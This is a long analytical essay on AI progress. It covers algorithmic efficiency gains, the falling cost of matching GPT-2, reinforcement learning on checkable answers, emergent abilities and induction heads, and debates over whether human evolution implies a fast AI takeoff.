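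Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Published estimates vary even more, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one of the higher ones. These estimates are uncertain because developers rarely disclose training compute, benchmarks stop being useful once models master them, and most estimates barely account for the second stage of training. Ho also concedes that the earlier study assumed every developer's methods were equally good, which may have biased its estimate.

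A tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs do not look different enough to account for that. Ho suggests that better data and a few scale-dependent improvements each explain part of the gain, but doubts that together they explain all of it. Better data fits well with the fact that models improved in the year before the review even though training compute grew little.

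Gundlach's experiments cannot show how much of the gain came from data. Fogelson, a co-author, has rejected the idea that data must explain whatever gain the team's figures do not. The team measured progress by loss, but training on text chosen to resemble a benchmark could raise the benchmark score substantially while barely changing the loss on ordinary web pages.

### From $43,000 to $73

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows how several kinds of progress combine. The programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote nanochat, a small open program for training language models, and described its results in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip per hour:

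32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after about three hours of training on a machine that rents for $24 an hour. The training cost $73, about 1/600 of what it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests how the reduction might break down into four factors, which multiply to 600. The last column gives each factor's share of the total on a logarithmic scale, so equal factors get equal shares.

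| Source | Cost reduction | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8-fold | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | 25% |
| Fitting the program to the hardware | 2.5-fold | 14% |

Byrnes offers these numbers as a plausibility check and did not measure them. The hardware factor comes from a trend of computation per dollar growing 30% a year, which compounds to about sixfold in seven years. The September experiment later gave broadly similar values for the other two large factors, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model recipes.

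Byrnes also argues that the categories have different prospects. Fitting a program to its hardware can bring only limited gains, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. Byrnes thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, not counting the Transformer and the corrected balance of parameters and data. Methods for handling long texts are probably very important, but Byrnes has no figure for them. Other advances, such as training models to reason or to process images, gave models new uses and are hard to express as savings in compute.

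Changes to nanochat since January provide some direct evidence. According to its *Leaderboard*, the training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours in March 2026, mainly because of a switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset. Karpathy had already tried three other datasets, and none had helped. The gain from new data depends heavily on the dataset, and testing is the only reliable way to measure it. The test is also noisy. When Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times, only four of the models beat GPT-2.

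Six days after that record, the time fell to 1.80 hours. All the new improvements came from an AI system that ran its own experiments on a smaller model, and they carried over to the full-sized one. At $24 an hour, that run would cost about $43, or one thousandth of the original price.

### Training on answers a program can check

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces what developers call a base model. Until 2024, most later training taught models to follow instructions and to give answers that people preferred. Developers then added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the version for mathematics and programming:

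1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a problem.
2. A program compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests.
3. The program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the rewarded text more likely and the rest less likely.

No person has to write or grade the reasoning. In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others:

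advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success influences training more than a common one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its R1-Zero model without examples of good reasoning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that this training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

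### What reasoning training was worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models, which is how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match one. They based their estimates on a curve fitted to the benchmark scores of OpenAI models trained with different amounts of compute. On a test of PhD-level science questions, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

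Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. Ho and Berg suggested that the gain was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer. Gundlach's later results for the Transformer at large compute budgets make that comparison look doubtful, although they measure loss rather than test scores.

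The method also has weaknesses, because Epoch had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and the fitted curve does not separate growing compute from other improvements in pretraining. Scores rose by more than five percentage points on most of the benchmarks Epoch examined, but showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth. For example, reasoning models were little better than ordinary ones at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

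Overall progress sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on a combined index rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and 15 per year afterwards. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed a speed-up, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause, though the timing alone does not prove it.

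### The contribution of longer answers

Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so some of their advantage comes from extra computation each time someone uses them. Ho and Berg tried to separate this from the effect of training by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They attributed about half of the compute-equivalent gain to training and half to the extra computation during use. These gains multiply, so a total gain of 10 would be the product of two gains of about 3.2.

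This comparison probably overstates the effect of training, because even without extended thinking the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one. A fairer method is to estimate how the newer model would score if its answers were as short as the older model's. The table shows the result in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain with answers of equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
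|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult school mathematics (MATH) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice competition problems (Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the 3.5 version with reasoning training added, and they rely on a straight line through only a few points. But on all three tests, the gain at equal answer length is smaller than the gain from longer answers, so longer answers probably account for most of the improvement between these two models.

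Training still matters because it taught the model to use long answers well. But an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much on every use, whereas extra pretraining is a one-time expense.

### New abilities or better choices?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model choose better among things it could already do, most of the credit belongs to pretraining. One way to investigate is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

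1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | Chance in 16 attempts | Chance in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 28% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. They checked solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand and found that most of the base model's successes included at least one valid line of reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They conclude that the training they studied made models produce good solutions more often but did not add new ones.

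In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model with 4 billion parameters alongside its trained version and replaced the base model's next token only where the two models' top choices disagreed. This changed about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in a typical answer.

| Method | Correct on 120 AIME problems | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
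| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens replaced | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The opening word "Alright" therefore produced about a third of the improvement. The trained model usually begins with this word, and it seems to lead the base model to answer in a more careful style. The later replacements produced more of the improvement, and Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce their benefit with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". The replacements also nearly doubled the length of the answers, so this experiment does not separate the effect of better token choices from that of longer reasoning.

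Results from chess suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than strengthen a model's most likely outputs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's most likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Raising a correct move in this way is a real gain in ability, even if the model could already make it, because a move that a model almost never makes is of little practical use.

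### Why the base model matters

When every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are zero, so there is no way to tell which attempt was best and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 15% of the time will nearly always have at least one success to learn from, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually have none.

DeepSeek ran into this limit or a similar one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The company succeeded after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more. But Zhang's 4-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its score, so a small model can benefit if its pretraining was good enough.

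Shen and colleagues measured this dependence by varying the amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning in their chess models. They summarised the results as:

score = *f*(pretraining loss) + *g* × (log₁₀ *C* − 20)

Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and *f* rises as pretraining loss falls. Each tenfold increase in *C* adds *g* to the score, and *g* was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining. Better pretraining therefore raised the score reached with a given amount of reinforcement learning and increased the gain from adding more. Starting reinforcement learning too early brought little benefit, but the best share of compute to spend on it grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% in a model with 20 million parameters. The team found a similar pattern in a language model with one billion parameters trained on mathematics. The formula applies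 only before scores level off.

Data from a stronger model can partly replace this process. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists AIME 2024 scores for two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, while the one trained on R1's written answers scored 72.6%. Another team then applied reinforcement learning to the second version and reached 79.7%. R1's answers helped this model more than reinforcement learning alone did, but R1 had to be trained first.

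### Which changes were small?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the best example here of a small change with a large effect. The procedure takes a few lines to describe, and in the early reasoning models it gave roughly a tenfold gain for less than 20% more training compute. The change was small only relative to the pretraining it built on, and much of the benefit required far more computation per answer.

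Forcing a model to begin with "Alright" is an even smaller change, but it recovers only part of a gain already seen with training. Changing 4% of the tokens is harder to call small, because selecting them requires a second, fully trained model.

Better data had a large effect and is simple to describe, but producing it took years of collecting, filtering and testing, and billions of dollars in payments to experts. The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 also came from many separate improvements, none of which would have been enough on its own.

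## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A model's loss falls smoothly as its training compute grows, but its abilities don't always improve as smoothly. Some language models have gone from guessing to competence when their developers made them larger and kept the same basic architecture. A sudden jump in ability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the design changed.

### Emergent abilities

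In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples.

| Ability | First model to do better than chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10^23 |
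| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The word-meaning test shows the risk of blaming a model's design too early. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the design might be at fault because it reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times as much compute.

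Some techniques also help only large models. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps beat asking for the answer directly only once training reached about 10^23 operations. Wei and colleagues stress that better data could lower these thresholds.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a task has *L* steps, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that errors are independent. If only a fully correct answer counts, then:

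chance of success = *p*^*L*

The table shows the result for ten steps.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99%, the number of correct steps rises by about a quarter, while the success rate on the whole task rises more than eightfold. A small test exaggerates the jump further. A model that gets half the steps right would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

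Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly in GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of fully correct answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

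Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves, but considered it an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on tests where the model makes only one choice. Even if all-or-nothing scoring produces the jumps, they still matter to anyone who needs a correct sum, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate the longest task that a model can complete half the time:

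length in steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

The same limit applies to a technique when each expert teaches it to two learners. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the limit from 69 steps to 693. Models that notice and correct their own mistakes can do better than the formula predicts.

### Loss thresholds

The way tests are scored does not explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On the other four, which cover exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

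The team also scored two of these benchmarks by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, and the threshold remained. The value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

Schaeffer's team had found that some jumps disappeared under another continuous measure, the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. But this score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On questions with two options, a model that is always certain but guesses at random has an average error of 0.5, while one that gives each option 50% has an error of 0.25. The Brier score may therefore improve smoothly partly because models become less overconfident.

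Du's models with the same loss had the same abilities, regardless of size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this also holds across architectures when the training data are the same. If so, a better architecture and more compute can both produce the same abilities, and an observer cannot tell from a jump in ability which one the developer used.

For many individual tasks, however, loss is a poor predictor. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them. On the other 28, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse or rose abruptly. Results on some tasks also differed in another group's experiments, so part of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the test.

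### Induction heads

The best-studied sudden change inside a language model is the formation of induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern that it has seen earlier in the same text. Suppose that a story contains an invented name made of two tokens, "Zel" and "kin". When "Zel" appears again, the model predicts "kin" as follows:

1. An attention head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with the one before it, so "kin" carries the information that it followed "Zel".
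2. At the second "Zel", a head in a later layer searches for a token with that mark and finds "kin".
3. The later head, which is the induction head, makes "kin" more likely as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 Transformers during training. Models with more than one layer formed induction heads early and within a short period. As they did, they became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which the team measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th.

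When the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models undid much of the improvement. This is strong evidence that the heads caused the improvement in small models, but the evidence for large ones is mostly correlational.

Induction heads form suddenly partly because their parts have to work together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) traces the sudden change to three interacting circuits, and a delay in one can hold up the whole mechanism. Training choices also affect the timing. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that models form the heads after fewer tokens when they process less text at each training step.

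The formation of induction heads appears as a small bump in the loss, but most sudden changes can't be seen in it because they happen at different times and averaging smooths them out. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) finds many of these changes by splitting the loss into parts.

The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an example of how little one skill can affect a model's average loss. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" loses about one bit more at the pronoun than a model that confidently predicts the right one. Averaged over a 70-character sentence, the difference is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice a wrong pronoun.

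### Differences between training runs

A jump can also depend on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small Transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. At many sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between.

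Suppose, as an invented example, that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the median score jumps from 5% to 90%. Researchers who train one model of each size would probably see a sudden breakthrough, even though the chance of success had grown gradually.

The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao's team used a continuous measure based on loss, so the split was not an artifact of the scoring. Highly successful runs also appeared only once the models had three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads per layer.

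The team found a similar split in 80 altered copies of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. After further training that included some exam questions, only some of the copies could answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, whereas all the copies of a model three times as large could. This jump came mainly from learning the format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects.

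In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such differences using ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

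In each run, the model succeeded when several attention heads learned which earlier tokens to attend to. The team took a model from just before this point and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from just after it. That change alone recovered most of the improvement, so the main obstacle had been learning which tokens to attend to.

A change of architecture, like an increase in size, can move a threshold, though the evidence here comes from one separate, artificial task. Each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and a Transformer had to discover which three. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time it found the right bits for another output. When the researchers steered its attention towards the right bits, it learned almost at once. An MLP-Mixer, a network that combines tokens without attention, did about ten times better than the Transformer at learning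 the pattern.

### Smooth trends and practical usefulness

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for models since GPT-3.5, measured on private computer code kept out of training (Pachocki, 2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. An observer could not have predicted the mathematical results from those percentages.

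The mathematical results arrived quickly, but that does not prove that the models crossed a threshold, because pretraining loss had started to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

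Loss also does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

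The reasoning models o1 and o3 score far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and also above GPT-4.5, which has a lower one.

A composite index captures the effect of reasoning training, but a one-point gain has no fixed practical value. Estimates of how much progress has sped up also depend on the scale. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in 2024 by 90% on its own index but by 40% on METR's measure, the length of tasks that models can complete.

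Usefulness can change abruptly while either kind of measure rises smoothly. Suppose that a ten-step job takes a person 60 minutes and that checking a model's attempt takes 20. If the attempt is wrong, the person does the whole job by hand. The average time with the model is:

20 + 60 × (1 − *p*^10)

At 80% accuracy per step, this comes to 74 minutes, so using the model wastes time. At 90% it is 59 minutes, which is barely worthwhile, and at 99% it is 26. Someone who tried the model at each stage might ignore it for years and then start using it every day. The accuracy needed depends on how long checking takes and how serious mistakes are, so the same model can be useful for some jobs and useless for others.

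### Could humans have crossed a threshold?

A modest increase in capacity can look like a new faculty. Cantlon and Piantadosi's pattern learner starts to find rules when its memory holds more than four or five items, and neural networks have similar thresholds. The gap between humans and chimpanzees could also look wider because some tasks fail unless every step is right. Detoxifying manioc, for example, takes several steps, and someone who gets most of them right may still be poisoned.

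This shows only that growth could explain the human case. It gives no reason to think that chimpanzees are just below a threshold. If they were, and individual animals varied as much as training runs do, a few might have crossed it. Some apes have learned symbols or passed a relational test, but none has learned language as a child does. The MLP-Mixer result also means a jump could come from a change in design.

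Engineers can train models of many sizes on either side of a jump in ability and see how the ability appears. The hominins between apes and modern humans are extinct, so psychologists can test only living apes and modern humans, and the results would fit either a gradual or a sudden rise in ability.

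## What human evolution implies for AI progress

Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people "takeoff". An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems that improve AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. The precedent forecasters cite most often is the step from ape to human. They argue that if modest changes to a brain had such large effects, modest changes to an AI system might too.

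### Evolution as evidence of high returns

The most detailed version of this argument comes from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. The key number in a reactor is *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, *k* measures how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. In a simplified version, the first round of improvement brings a gain of 1, and each later round brings *k* times the gain of the one before:

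total gain after *n* rounds = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^(*n*−1)

If *k* is 0.8, the total never exceeds 5. If *k* is 1.1, it reaches 57 after 20 rounds and keeps growing.

Yudkowsky uses hominin evolution to argue that the returns on improving a mind are high. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the next step, to *Homo sapiens*, took 1.8 million. Yudkowsky admits that these species are arbitrary markers, but brain size also grew at a steady or rising rate.

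The mathematics of natural selection adds a limit. If a mutation raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, in a population of *N*, then:

chance that it spreads to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through it, which takes 875 generations. A mutation with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and takes about 26,000 generations, or about 650,000 years. If the benefits of better brains had shrunk sharply as brains improved, hominin brains would almost have stopped evolving.

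Yudkowsky also argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better algorithms. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if more thinking had been of little use, a more efficient brain should have evolved to be smaller and use less energy. Instead brains grew, so better algorithms must have made extra neurons more useful. If size alone had been enough, he thinks, human-level intelligence would have evolved sooner.

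The biological evidence gives this last step little support. Humans and chimpanzees share their cortical cell types and most of their wiring, and the energy that extra neurons need could also explain why brain growth took so long. The formulas also measure offspring, not intelligence. If slightly cleverer individuals win most of the contests for mates or status, a tiny gain in ability can bring a large gain in offspring. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken the inference. The fossil record is therefore good evidence that better brains kept helping hominins reproduce, but weaker evidence that each improvement made them much more intelligent.

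### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that natural selection was not favouring skill at technology or science in apes. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and selection began to favour these skills, they could improve quickly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes the further argument that knowledge mostly benefits the group, while selection acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know.

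Unlike evolution, AI developers select directly for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly. Smooth progress could still be very fast. In Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

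In a written debate, Yudkowsky responded that hominins evolved brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and that the same kind of brain could later design nuclear power plants (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to an ape's brain can add many abilities at once, and that AI researchers could come across a similar change. He concedes that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for general ability, but sees no reason to assume that it will be smooth.

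This reply overstates the brain's role. Nuclear power plants also required thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and people with modern brains lived without farming for most of their history. The change to the brain produced a learner that could take part in this accumulation of knowledge. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee's tools and a power plant.

A different weakness of Christiano's argument is that AI developers do not always optimise directly for what they want. Ngo gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text in the hope that it would also learn other skills. Some of those skills, such as arithmetic, appeared abruptly as models grew. Unlike apes, developers can notice new skills and train for them, so a large gap between what a model could easily learn and what it has learned is unlikely to last for millions of years,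 though it could still last for years.

Researchers can also overlook good ideas. Ngo points out that the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. If an idea mainly replaces compute, growing compute will smooth out the effect of finding it late, but a late discovery causes a bigger jump if the idea makes compute more valuable. The Transformer makes compute more valuable, since its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. If researchers had found it ten years later, progress would have been slower before the discovery and more sudden after it.

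### The genome as a bottleneck

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope attributes the human jump in ability to something that AI development lacks. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and safety methods fail to keep up. Pope starts from the fact that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because only its genes reach the next generation.

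The genome has little room for knowledge. At two bits per letter, 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes. If each of the 16.3 billion neurons in the human cortex has 10,000 synapses, the genome has less than one bit for every 27,000 synapses. It can carry rules for growing a brain and for learning, but not what the brain has learned.

Pope estimates how much learning this wastes:

2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

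A human brain makes roughly a billion updates in the time genetic evolution makes one. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Treating a brain update as equal to a genome update is crude, but the margin for error is large. Culture would advance more slowly than genes only if it preserved less than about one part in a billion.

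AI developers don't spend their compute this way. They put much of it into a few large training runs, not into billions of learners that they soon delete. They do train many new models from scratch, but this wastes little, because each generation of models uses much more compute than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used this share of the newest one's compute:

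1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9, or about 11%

Even perfect reuse of the earlier training would therefore bring only a small gain.

Pope's argument is stronger for training than for use. A language model also works things out while it answers users, but this normally doesn't change its parameters. If developers found a good way to combine what millions of running copies learn, they would remove a milder version of the animals' bottleneck. Pope names two other possible causes of a fast takeoff: AI systems that do AI research and AI systems that gather their own training data. Pope expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly start a process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it.

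### A new, brain-like design

Steven Byrnes thinks a small genome implies a simple design. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and offers the human brain as proof that one is possible. In his account, the cortex is largely one learning algorithm repeated across its surface. It evolved for life on the savannah, but people used it to invent farming, science and rockets.

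Byrnes doubts that language models will reach superintelligence and expects a different kind of AI to do it suddenly. Byrnes estimates that going from the first impressive version to a superhuman one might take no more than about 30 person-years of research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives part of the reasoning. Some people think researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, while others expect a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes holds the first view and believes that the history of language models supports it, because changes to the core algorithm since the Transformer have brought only modest gains. Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI to need little compute and no large body of training text, so researchers could test ideas quickly.

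Chimpanzees are a problem for the idea that a simple core is enough. Their cortex has the same layers and repeating circuits as ours, but they have not invented farming. Byrnes could answer that an almost complete design may still achieve little, as a sudden takeoff requires. But if the missing ingredients were size, time and culture, an AI would still need them after its developers found the core.

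A simple algorithm can also be hard to find. The Transformer takes only a few pages to describe, but researchers worked on neural networks for more than half a century before inventing it. Its history is a poor precedent for a sudden takeoff, because its advantage became large only as developers added compute.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses a family tree of past designs to examine how different a new kind of AI would have to be. The tree runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through deep learning to the Transformer and today's reasoning models. A brain is also a neural network, so a brain-like AI would probably share the older branches with language models. If so, researchers may have less left to discover than the phrase "new paradigm" suggests. This makes an early breakthrough more plausible but gives little indication of how abrupt it would be.

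### Sutskever's slope and the age of scaling

At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed a graph of brain mass against body mass. Most mammals lie along one line, and hominins along a steeper one. *An observation on self-play* reports that Sutskever took this as a hint that AI researchers have found only the first of several scaling laws.

The graph cannot support that conclusion by itself. An AI scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, but neither axis of Sutskever's graph measures performance. Evidence from AI supports Sutskever's point better. The Transformer has a larger scaling exponent than the LSTM, and reasoning models improve when they use more compute on each answer.

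In 2017, Sutskever proposed that competition among hominins drove the hominin trend. Once other hominins became the main threat, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals was an advantage, and the rivals kept improving. The AI counterpart is self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go and strong players of the video game Dota 2, but not the breadth of a language model. If Sutskever is right about hominins, Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns on intelligence is weaker, because social competition would let small gains in ability bring large gains in offspring.

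In an interview in November 2025, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and predicted a new age of research from 2026. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform AI. This view has held up badly for pretraining, since Cotra and colleagues found that loss fell faster from early 2026 and OpenAI's models advanced in mathematics. Sutskever may still have been right that new research would matter more. Companies changed their methods as well as their budgets, and they have not published enough to show how much each contributed.

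### Matching the parts of brains and networks

All these arguments depend on which part of a brain corresponds to which part of an AI system. The usual pairings are useful but imperfect.

| Human case | AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Training code, including the architecture | Genes also build the brain and the body, and shape some behaviour directly |
| Neurons and synapses | Units and parameters | One neuron can do the work of several artificial units |
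| Length of childhood | Length of training | A child learns in real time, while developers can process many texts at once |
| Culture | Training data | Children choose, question and practise, and their teachers adapt to them |
| Natural selection | Researchers | Researchers can plan ahead and borrow ideas from unrelated designs |

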